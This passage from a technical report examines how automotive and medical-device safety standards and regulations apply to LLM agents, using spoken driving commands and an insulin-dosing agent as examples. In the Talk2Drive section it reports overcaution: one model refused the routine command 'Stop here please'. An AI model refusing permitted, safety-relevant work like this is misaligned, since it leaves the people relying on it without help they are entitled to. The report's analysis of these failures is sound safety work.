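| Car moves into an occupied motorway lane | Attentive driver | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| The same | Nobody | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |
| Car ignores a spoken "stop" with a pedestrian ahead | Driver with a brake pedal | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | ASIL A |
| The same | Nobody | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | ASIL C |

Another team could reasonably choose different ratings, and a one-point difference changes the result by one level. Controllability is probably the hardest of the three to judge. A European code of practice for driver assistance suggests testing with 20 drivers. If all 20 avoid the accident, the team can be 95% confident that at least 86% of drivers would. That is below the 90% boundary for C2, but engineers generally accept such a test as support for that rating.

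The volunteers in such a test are also new to the system. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter *Safety Systems* (2025), the editor describes a hire car whose cruise control read speed signs and adjusted the speed. He kept his foot near the brake throughout but suspected that months without a mishap might make him complacent. A driver who has given a thousand successful lane commands may react more slowly to the next one than the volunteers did.

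### Whether decomposition leaves the LLM with a low level

ASIL decomposition replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels, which the team assigns to independent parts of the system. ASIL C can become B plus A, or C plus QM. ASIL D can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the team must show that no single cause is likely to defeat both.

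The lane command has an ASIL C requirement that the car not move into an occupied lane. The two parts would be the LLM and a conventional checker with its own radar.

With B plus A, the LLM would carry ASIL A and the checker only ASIL B. The LLM would then have to keep the car out of occupied lanes even if the checker failed. An LLM that receives only the driver's words cannot do that, because it has no data on where the other cars are. Giving it the radar data would make this possible but would make the LLM and the checker less independent of each other. The LLM would also have to meet the software requirements for ASIL A, starting with a specification.

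C plus QM is allowed and leaves the LLM with no safety level, but the checker must still meet the full ASIL C. The team must also route every steering command through the checker and prevent the LLM's software from interfering with it, for example by taking up memory or computing time the checker needs.

The checker can block a dangerous move, but if the LLM ignores a request to stop, there is no command to block. The driver of a supervised car can press the brake pedal, but a driverless taxi would need something like a stop button wired separately from the LLM. The checker also has no information about what the driver wanted, so it will allow a move into an empty left lane even if that lane leads to the wrong motorway.

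False alarms can be dangerous too, since needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated drives, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per drive at 95% confidence. A radar's failure to detect a motorcycle between two lanes is another functional insufficiency, so the checker needs an ISO 21448 analysis even if its software meets ASIL C.

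### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Both standards predate generative AI and have had only limited extensions for AI, according to *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, slides in which Ramesh, a General Motors researcher, gives his own opinion. The main extension is ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

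ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system. It also extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies, adding a model of how errors arise. Developers derive safety requirements and countermeasures from this model. Hazard analysis still follows the two older standards, so the lane command's ASIL and acceptance criterion would not change.

Data gets its own life cycle, with requirements, design, verification, safety analysis and maintenance. For the lane command, the requirements might include recordings of drivers with many accents, at motorway noise levels. The buyer of a general-purpose LLM cannot follow this process for the original training data, as with learning assurance in aviation.

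ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for every use of AI, because the uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. ISO/PAS 8800 instead helps each project build its own assurance argument. This approach does not rule out LLMs, but two teams could follow the document and produce arguments of very different quality.

The document's scope also creates a difficulty for models that run on a developer's servers. ISO includes how AI outside the vehicle affects the vehicle's safety, but not how that AI is developed. A carmaker that sends the driver's words to a hosted LLM must therefore deal with the LLM's wrong answers, even though the document does not cover the training that produced them.

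#### Value alignment

ISO/PAS 8800 has a few short sections on value alignment. According to Feakins and colleagues, it defines this as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". It suggests five measures, which they matched to techniques for LLMs.

| Measure | How it might apply to the lane command | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Search for wordings that make the car do something dangerous | Model developer or carmaker |
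| Ethical framework | Argue in a structured way that the function is ethically acceptable | Carmaker |
| Value specification | State in the system prompt what the model should put first | Carmaker |
| Reward modelling | Train the model with scores that reflect people's preferences | Mostly the model developer |
| Robustness testing | Check that rewording a command does not change the manoeuvre | Carmaker |

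Robustness testing is probably the most useful of these to a carmaker because it produces error rates that the team can compare with an acceptance criterion. Value specification is the cheapest, but Feakins and colleagues consider it untested in safety-critical uses until somebody tests it in the actual vehicle.

Intent and values can also conflict. When a driver says "speed up" in a school zone, the intent is clear, but the car should not follow it. Training a model to refuse such requests can make it refuse acceptable ones too.

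#### Revisions under way

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. On 7 October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a planned series of full international standards, which will define terms and concepts. According to Ramesh, the committee is considering whether to include LLM-based systems. Ramesh sees two ways to handle them, either making a human fully responsible or verifying each output while the system runs. Work on two supporting reports began in June. DIN, the German standards institute, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

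The next edition of ISO 26262 is further along. National bodies began a 12-week vote on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026, so voting should close in early January 2027. DIN's *Road vehicles* lists Part 2 at the draft stage as well. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the certification company UL Solutions, forecasts publication in 2027 at the earliest, with updates for AI. The 2018 edition applies until then, and the new edition will exempt systems already in development when it is published. The draft of Part 8 still excludes nominal performance, so misread commands will probably remain covered by ISO 21448.

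### The Talk2Drive experiment

Feakins and colleagues give the most direct evidence of how general-purpose LLMs handle spoken driving commands. In Talk2Drive, a program called Whisper turns speech into text, which the LLM receives with a prompt for the current setting. The LLM then chooses a script that operates the vehicle. For each of four models, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. They switched off the models' memory of earlier commands and ran everything in a test environment.

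They compared each choice with that of a simple program that looks for keywords.

| Model | Mean time from speech to action | Longest time | Agreement with the keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 (63%) |

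At 30 metres a second, a car covers 55 metres in GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean time and more than 3 kilometres in 105 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, and the length of its reasoning is hard to bound. The researchers dropped a larger reasoning model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow to test.

Speech recognition took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average and caused errors of its own. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Its average in each of the four runs was between 9% and 17%. The worst case was 112.5%, or nine errors in an eight-word sentence. That sentence may have been "I want to leave easily after the event", which Whisper turned into Welsh.

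The models often acted on such text anyway. The transcript of "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" that reached Gemini contained only the word "you", and Gemini selected the stop action. That was the expected action, but one word could hardly have conveyed the request, and Gemini may have picked a likely action for an intersection. In Claude's run, Whisper returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude selected a change to the left lane. Ordinary code can remove this triggering condition by blocking empty or implausible transcripts before they reach the model.

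GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Stop here please" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models stopped the car. No component had failed, so the refusal is a clear case of functional insufficiency. Testing the speech recogniser or the brakes would not have revealed it.

The agreement figures measure how often each model matched the keyword program, which Feakins and colleagues stress is not ground truth. For "Please speed up", the program and all four models chose to change to the left lane, so a model that simply sped up would have been counted as wrong. Thirty commands are too few to rank the models. At 95% confidence, GPT-5.2's true agreement rate could be between 51% and 85%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's between 37% and 75%. Whisper's transcripts also differed from run to run, so the models did not all receive the same text.

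The study was designed to show that these failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. It used general-purpose models that their developers have since replaced, and newer models may well refuse less often and answer faster. A safety case would still need evidence about the particular model in the car.

### Vision-language-action models in production cars

Carmakers have moved to models built for driving. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text and outputs the path the car should follow, rather than choosing from a list of scripts. The carmaker or its supplier trains the model on driving data.

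Two Chinese companies have put such models into customers' cars on a large scale. Li Auto began updating the cars of nearly a million users to version 2.0 of its VLA system on 10 September 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). The company's earlier VLA model could already follow instructions such as "drive slower" and "change to the right lane", according to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*. XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation system on 22 September. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the system retains 30 seconds of information about the road and predicts other road users' movements up to six seconds ahead. XPeng has since announced a way to run the system on older chips, according to Sia's *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models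 to Orin-X Chips* (2026).

XPeng's chairman also said in September that its G9L model would interpret vague speech and send driving instructions directly to the car (每日经济新闻, *何小鹏：G9L将搭载“VLA+VLM舱驾一体”功能*, 2026). Talk2Drive tried out this function on a laptop.

The chip maker NVIDIA supplies VLA models called Alpamayo to other companies. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a version with 2 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning only when a situation requires it. On the company's car computer, this version takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to path. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels less than 6 metres in that time. Purpose-built models have therefore removed much of the delay that Feakins and colleagues measured, although these are typical times rather than guaranteed maximums.

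The licence for a larger version, Alpamayo 2 Super, lets carmakers train the model further and sell the result, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. A carmaker can freeze such a model and test the exact version it sells.

NVIDIA is also the most explicit about what runs beside the model. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an AI system handles the main driving task while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. This resembles the split between an LLM at QM and a checker that carries the full ASIL, but in its description NVIDIA does not assign an ASIL to either system or identify the AI system as Alpamayo. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's full driving software includes Alpamayo along with a policy and safety evaluator and conventional driving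 software.

The reports on Li Auto's and XPeng's September rollouts describe new features and faster responses but do not mention a separate safety system, though the cars may well have one. Li Auto's chief executive, Li Xiang, criticised the traditional approach at a company event in June. He said that functional safety puts avoiding liability first, and that truly intelligent machines must protect people and be safer than humans, according to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026).

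Li has a point, because a car can meet every requirement of ISO 26262 and still drive badly. But ISO 21448 already allows acceptance criteria such as "safer than a human driver", and the maker has to produce evidence that the car meets them. At the same event, Li Auto gave its model's response time as 0.28 seconds, against 0.45 for a human, and said this shortens the stopping distance at 120 km/h by about 6 metres. The arithmetic is right, but a faster response does not help if the model misinterprets the scene.

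XPeng plans to keep its model active while a person drives. The first such function, due in December 2026, adjusts how strongly the car slows down when the driver eases off the accelerator. XPeng says it reduces brake pedal use in congested traffic by 95% (凤凰网科技, *小鹏推出“图灵AI共驾*, 2026). If drivers get used to leaving the pedal alone, they may be slower to reach it when the model fails to brake. The function's controllability rating should therefore be based on tests with drivers who have used it for months.

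## Medical devices and changes made after approval

Carmakers now send new driving models to customers' cars as software updates. In the United States, a company that wants to change a medical device must first assess whether the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company usually needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These rules are hard to reconcile with LLM agents because developers replace the models so often. Still, the main software standard for medical devices, IEC 62304, is easier for an LLM to satisfy than IEC 61508, at least on paper.

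### Software classes and the probability of failure

IEC 62304 sets out processes for planning, specifying, designing, testing, releasing and maintaining medical software. It has no SILs and no target failure rate. Under a separate risk management standard, ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risk, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use. The manufacturer also sets its own limit for acceptable risk. Following IEC 62304, including its software tests, does not show that the finished device meets its users' needs. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* explains that other standards cover that final validation.

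The software safety class determines how many of IEC 62304's requirements apply. Software is class A if its failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, class B if failure could lead to a non-serious injury, and class C if failure could lead to death or serious injury. For example, class B software needs a documented architecture, and class C software also needs a detailed design for each unit.

When choosing the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the probability of software failure is 1. The accompanying explanation limits this assumption to classification, but manufacturers tend to overlook it, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical software. For the risk analysis, the institute recommends estimating the real probability of a software fault.

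IEC 61508 counts careful development towards a numerical failure target, which is nearly the opposite of the convention in IEC 62304. IEC 62304 does not require a claim about such a target, so it is easier for an LLM to meet.

A risk control outside the software can lower the class. According to the Johner Institute, this control can be a second, independent software system on its own hardware that checks the results and intervenes when they are wrong, or a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. The manufacturer has to show that the control works, usually through usability tests if it relies on a person. A monitor inside the same software system may reduce the risk, but it does not lower the class.

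### An LLM as software of unknown provenance

Software of unknown provenance (SOUP) is existing software that was not developed for the medical device, or software without adequate development records. A general-purpose LLM meets both descriptions. A buyer can meet most of IEC 62304's requirements for SOUP without the supplier's help.

| What the manufacturer has to do | What this means for an LLM on a supplier's servers |
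|---|---|
| Record the name, maker and exact version | Possible if the supplier offers dated versions, but the server software and content filters may have no version number |
| State the functions and performance the device needs (classes B and C) | Possible for a narrow task, such as "extract the glucose value, its unit and the time" |
| State the hardware and software the SOUP needs (classes B and C) | The supplier chooses them, so the manufacturer can specify little beyond the interface |
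| Evaluate any list of known faults that the supplier publishes (classes B and C) | Suppliers publish test results and descriptions of typical weaknesses, but no list of the inputs that cause errors |
| Plan how to handle upgrades, fixes and withdrawal | Possible, but the supplier sets the dates |

A manufacturer can meet the requirement on known faults without learning much. It must evaluate at least the faults that the supplier publishes for the version in use. For a conventional database, the published list might include a rounding error in a particular function, and the manufacturer can avoid that function. If an LLM supplier publishes no list, the manufacturer has nothing to evaluate and still meets the requirement.

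An LLM is therefore easier to fit into IEC 62304 than into IEC 61508, which requires the buyer of existing software to gather evidence about its design. The easier fit doesn't make the device any safer. In class C software, the manufacturer has to document the detailed design of its own smallest units, while the LLM, the least understood component, needs only a statement of requirements, a version number and tests. IEC 62304 does put the effort where it is useful, into risk controls around the model, if the manufacturer carries out the ISO 14971 analysis well, so an assessor should spend most of the time on that analysis.

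### The second edition of IEC 62304

IEC is revising the standard and forecasts publication in October 2028, though the Johner Institute thinks 2029 is more realistic. The institute reported in July 2026 that the first committee draft had attracted just under 1,500 comments and that a second draft would follow within weeks.

The new edition will cover all health software, including fitness apps. Two levels of process rigour will replace the three classes. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I essentially replaces class A, and Level II replaces classes B and C.

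The draft scope explicitly includes software with AI, but BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software* shows that it excludes data quality and the validation of AI's "emergent characteristics or functionality". IEC refers manufacturers to other standards for both. An LLM's ability to understand a patient's own description of a symptom is probably an emergent characteristic, since nobody programmed it. Christian Kaestner, a member of the project team, says in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the first draft has new requirements for planning AI development. The summary of his talk describes AI's small role in the standard as deliberate.

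Other documents are meant to fill the gap. DIN's *Medical devices* (2026) lists ISO/TS 24971-2, guidance from June 2026 on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. A draft of IEC 63450, on testing medical devices that use AI, was open for public comment in Germany until 24 September, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### An agent that proposes insulin doses

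People with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin often start with a low dose and raise it step by step until their morning blood glucose is in a target range, such as 80 to 130 mg/dL. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which does damage over months or years, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours and can kill them.

Suppose an LLM agent talks to patients by phone, records their readings and symptoms, and proposes the next dose. It makes one proposal a week for each of 10,000 patients, or 520,000 proposals a year.

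#### With a clinician confirming each dose

The clinician's check is a risk control outside the software, so the manufacturer might hope for a lower class. Suppose clinicians miss one dangerous proposal in ten, and one in 20 of those they miss causes a serious injury. (These figures are invented.) With the probability of software failure set to 1, the probability of serious injury is

1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

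or one in 200. Few manufacturers could defend that as acceptable, so the software stays in class C.

The risk analysis can use an estimate of how often the agent really fails. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, the expected number of serious injuries a year is

520,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2.6

The one-in-ten figure could easily be too optimistic for a clinician who confirms hundreds of proposals a day. The clinician also needs information that did not pass through the agent. Suppose a patient says "one-eighteen" and the agent records 180. A reading of 118 is within the target range, but 180 calls for more insulin. The screen shows "glucose 180, raise the dose from 20 to 24 units", which is what a clinician would expect to see. If the glucose meter sends its readings directly to the clinician's screen, the clinician can see the mistake.

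#### Acting alone

Without the clinician's check, every dangerous proposal would reach a patient, and the same figures give 26 serious injuries a year. Some patients would notice a strange dose, but many cannot judge whether 24 units is right.

The manufacturer could replace the clinician's check with a conventional dose calculator on separate hardware. The clinician would enter a treatment plan once, and the calculator would work out each dose from the plan and the readings. It could also limit each change to 20%. However, four increases of 20% would take a dose from 20 units to more than 41, and with three days between changes, the fourth would come nine days after the first. The calculator therefore also needs a maximum total dose and a rule against any increase after a low reading.

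However, a calculator cannot correct false inputs. Readings can come straight from the meter, but the agent usually learns about symptoms through conversation. If a patient says "I was a bit shaky last night" and the agent does not record it as a possible sign of low glucose, the calculator may raise the dose when it should lower it. A yes-or-no question on the patient's screen would catch many such cases and is easy to test.

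An insulin agent also has no simple safe state, since stopping insulin is harmful too. A reasonable fallback is to block any increase, tell the patient to contact the clinic, and meanwhile follow instructions the clinician wrote in advance.

Automatic dosing already exists. According to the FDA, SmartAdjust, a conventional program for people aged six or older with type 1 diabetes, automatically increases, decreases and pauses a pump's insulin delivery. It uses current and predicted glucose values from a sensor rather than conversation as input.

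### UpDoc, a cleared insulin device

The American company UpDoc sells a device that closely resembles the agent with a separate dose calculator. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices that FDA has authorised went through this process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. UpDoc's comparison device was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator in which patients enter their data on a keypad.

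UpDoc is a class II device, which in FDA's system means moderate risk. FDA's device classes I to III are separate from IEC 62304's software classes. UpDoc is a prescription device intended to help manage medication for adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rules and the glucose targets. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" (the UpDoc Agent) and a separate "Clinical Service". Patients can report data by voice or text, and the software computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings.

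The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes limits on what the conversation can cause. A dose change cannot exceed 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, without trying to diagnose the symptom.

The evidence consisted of software testing under IEC 62304, cybersecurity testing and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the device safely. The company performed no clinical testing for the submission. The public documents don't include a figure for how often the agent records a spoken reading incorrectly, though the confidential submission may have included one.

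FDA's documents never mention a language model. In June 2026 the company announced clearance of what it called the first such software with patient-facing LLMs, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, initially could not tell whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* identifies the announced clearance as the December one and describes the dosing logic as a locked algorithm, with the language model handling the conversation. But the trade news site MedTech Dive reported after FDA's August discussion paper that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way".

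These accounts are compatible if the regulated function is the dose calculation and the LLM only collects the inputs for it. UpDoc would then be a precedent for using an LLM to collect inputs for a conventional calculator, but not for letting an LLM choose a dose. Innolitics reaches a similar conclusion and considers the main risk to be that the model extracts or passes on the wrong facts. Similar devices are hard to count because FDA's public list does not identify which ones use LLMs. The agency has said it will explore ways to tag them, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

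### What FDA asks about generative AI

FDA has no binding requirements specific to generative AI. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed devices that use generative AI in November 2024, and discussed their use in mental health in November 2025. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts called for distinguishing products that people buy directly from prescription devices with clinical oversight.

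In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and does not set out what evidence a company will need. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects formal policy may be months or years away.

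FDA's discussion paper grades risk on two scales. The first is how much the device does, from giving general information to directing a person to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA rates the risk of advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as high, even though the device only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. An agent that acts alone would be rated higher.

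FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the model inside it. The process would resemble how medicine assesses doctors, starting with benchmarks in ten areas. For the insulin agent, these would include tests of how it handles unit conversions, implausible values, rephrased questions, different accents and attempts to lead it outside its task, and whether it recognises when a patient needs urgent help. Sending every patient to hospital would also count as a failure.

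The next step is evidence from more realistic use, which could come from past patient data, a trial in which the device's outputs are hidden from those providing care, actors playing patients, clinicians judging real cases, or a prospective study. FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

Lenz (2026) finds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that this fits existing processes but leaves out an earlier step, which is writing the design requirements that acceptance criteria should come from. FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device with variable outputs. Engineers face the same specification problem under IEC 61508, and choosing benchmarks does not solve it. For example, a 99% pass mark for unit conversions has no meaning for safety until someone works out what errors in the remaining 1% would do to patients.

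#### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring afterwards

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before approval covers one model version and one test population, while monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy for device makers, so it has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to adopt them.

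The insulin agent shows the harm such a trade could cause. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, so that ten of the 10,000 patients receive one each week. If clinicians review a random 1% of the conversations, or 100 a week, and recognise every error they see, they will find the first dangerous instruction after ten weeks on average. By then, about 100 patients will have received one. Monitoring works much better when it targets signs of harm, such as low glucose readings after a dose increase, and when a dose calculator limits the harm each error can do.

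#### Information from the model's developer

FDA has raised the idea of a voluntary "master file" in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information, such as training data sources, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file without necessarily seeing it. This would partly solve the problem that a deployer cannot examine how the developer trained the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any use and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety. FDA recognises that model developers have little incentive to take part.

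The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups want FDA to hold the technology companies responsible, arguing that the makers of a tool are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is strong when a company trains its own model, but a company that uses someone else's may know little more about the model than the hospital does.

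### What can change an agent's behaviour

A conventional device behaves the same way until the manufacturer releases new software or somebody changes its settings. An LLM agent's behaviour depends on more factors, and parties other than the manufacturer control several of them.

| Item | Who can change it | Possible effect on the insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model developer | The agent interprets "half my usual" differently |
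| Content filters | Model developer | The agent refuses to discuss injections |
| Server software and processors | Model developer or cloud company | Different rounding tips a close choice between two tokens |
| System prompt and sampling settings | Device maker | A request for shorter replies makes the agent skip the question about symptoms |
| Tools | Device maker or their suppliers | A meter's interface switches from mg/dL to mmol/L |
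| Retrieved documents | Device maker or clinic | A clinic uploads a new insulin protocol |
| Memory | The agent, during use | A note that the patient "often feels shaky" makes the agent ignore a warning sign |

Memory and retrieved documents can change the agent's behavior every day without a software release. To limit this, the manufacturer could restrict the agent's memory to dates, doses and readings in fixed fields, and let the agent retrieve documents only from an approved set.

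### Predetermined change control plans

US law lets FDA approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if FDA authorises the plan, changes made within the plan need no new submission. Citeline's *Full Speed Ahead* describes the purpose as prior approval of anticipated changes. FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

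Under the guidance, a plan has three parts. It describes the intended modifications specifically enough for someone to verify each one. It gives a protocol for making them, which covers the data, any retraining, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each modification, alone and combined with the others. The modifications must not change the device's intended use.

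UpDoc's plan covers new insulin products, extra dosing features, new ways of entering data, and changes to default values, definitions and the user interface. FDA records that every change must pass all its tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

The interface changes include adding languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. For a keypad app, this mainly means translating text. An agent that also had to hold conversations in Mandarin would receive a new set of inputs, and its earlier tests in English would be weak evidence of how well it understands numbers spoken in Mandarin. A plan for an LLM device should therefore treat a new language as a change to the model's task.

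#### Whether a new base model could qualify

None of the categories in UpDoc's plan mentions replacing a language model. The company would have to assess separately whether such a change needs a new submission. According to the clearance letter, failing to make a required submission would amount to adulteration and misbranding. If a supplier changed a hosted model without notice, a device maker could miss a required submission without knowing it.

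A future change plan might include replacing the model. The law does not exclude this as long as the device stays within its intended use, and FDA's discussion paper suggests that a manufacturer could repeat the original benchmarks on a modified device, possibly under a change plan. However, the replacement is hard to describe in advance. A manufacturer can specify "add insulin product X", but for a model that does not exist yet, it can only specify tests that the model has to pass.

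Whether tests are enough depends on what the model does. If the LLM only fills in a form with a glucose value, a unit and a time, the manufacturer can define a correct answer for every test conversation. If the model makes no errors in 3,000 representative conversations, the manufacturer can claim an error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Such a plan seems defensible, especially if patients confirm each value on their screen. If the LLM chooses the dose or decides which symptoms matter, no list of tests covers what a new model might do differently, and a new submission would be more appropriate.

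The plan also has to prevent a manufacturer from trying models until one passes. Suppose the error rate of each candidate is exactly at the limit, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. With five such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The manufacturer should therefore use one set of conversations to choose a single candidate, then run the final test on a set that nobody has used before.

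Even a manufacturer willing to file a new submission may run out of time. FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc. If a supplier withdraws a model with six months' notice and the new review also takes 85 days, the manufacturer has about three months to choose a replacement, test it and write the submission. A manufacturer that uses a model with published weights avoids this deadline because it can keep running the model.

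#### Modifications under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has no equivalent of an advance plan that a regulator approves. Each modification starts with an authorised request that describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis then determines the life cycle stage from which developers must repeat the work. Part 3 highly recommends reverifying the changed software modules at every SIL and revalidating the complete system at SIL 3 and 4.

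For conventional code, the impact analysis saves work by showing which modules a change cannot affect. New weights can affect every answer, so the analysis always leads to a full retest. It saves work again if the agent is outside the safety function. On the reactor, a deployer who replaces the model without changing the pressure trip has to recheck the agent's failure modes, its independence from the trip and the demand rate, but not the trip's software.

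## What an assessor or regulator would have to accept

A deployer can recheck the reactor agent after changing its model, but someone else usually has to accept the result. Under IEC 61508 that person is an assessor, often from a private certification body that the deployer pays. The EU also has notified bodies, mostly private companies, which member states designate to carry out assessments required by law. Regulators such as FDA, EASA and the authorities that approve new types of car can refuse or withdraw permission.

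A functional safety certificate does not bind a regulator. Under Britain's rules on major accident hazards, the company running a large chemical site submits a safety report. The Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulator must stop the plant from operating if the company's measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. The company could cite a SIL 2 certificate for the reactor's trip as evidence, but it would still have to explain what the LLM agent does.

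If the European Commission lists a standard as harmonised, products that follow it are presumed to meet the EU legal requirements it covers. ISO 13849-1 has had this status for machinery, but IEC 61508 has not.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories always need a notified body. Two of these concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in, for which the notified body examines only the learning system.

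A robot maker that used an LLM to decide when the arm must stop would need to know whether a frozen model is "self-evolving". The regulation does not define the term, which most naturally describes behaviour that changes after delivery and so would exclude frozen weights. The drafting history supports this reading, because the Commission's 2021 proposal covered all AI systems that ensure safety functions and the final text is narrower. A cautious lawyer could argue that training is also a kind of evolution, and that the risk from an unpredictable model remains after its developer stops training it.

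An agent with a memory is harder to exclude. If it writes notes during one shift and reads them in the next, its behaviour changes in use even though its weights do not, which fits the phrase "partially self-evolving" fairly well. A manufacturer relying on the narrow reading should therefore erase the notes as well as freeze the weights.

If the LLM only plans the arm's movements and a certified laser scanner stops the arm, the LLM does not ensure a safety function and these two categories do not apply. The regulation still requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to be designed so that they do not act beyond their defined task and movement space and people can correct them at any time.

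A factory that adds an agent to a robot it already owns may take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the change creates a new hazard that the original manufacturer did not plan for and that requires new protective devices or changes to the safety control system.

### The AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the product laws the Act lists, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The list includes the laws on machinery, pressure equipment and medical devices. The Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own legislation.

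The result for a robot therefore depends on the Machinery Regulation. If a frozen LLM is not "self-evolving", the manufacturer may be able to assess it without a notified body, in which case the LLM also falls outside this high-risk category.

The Act defines safety components more broadly than an engineer would expect, including components whose failure endangers people even if they perform no safety function. If a supplier sells the batch reactor with the agent built in, a regulator could argue that the agent is a safety component because a wrong feed rate can burst the vessel. The supplier could answer that the trip prevents this, so the agent's failure alone endangers nobody. An agent at usage level C could therefore be outside the safety function under IEC 61508 and still be high-risk under the AI Act.

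The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. The data requirement is hard to meet for the same reason as in aviation, which is that the deployer did not choose the LLM's training data. The Act helps somewhat, because since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of each model's capabilities and limitations. Most free and open-source models are exempt.

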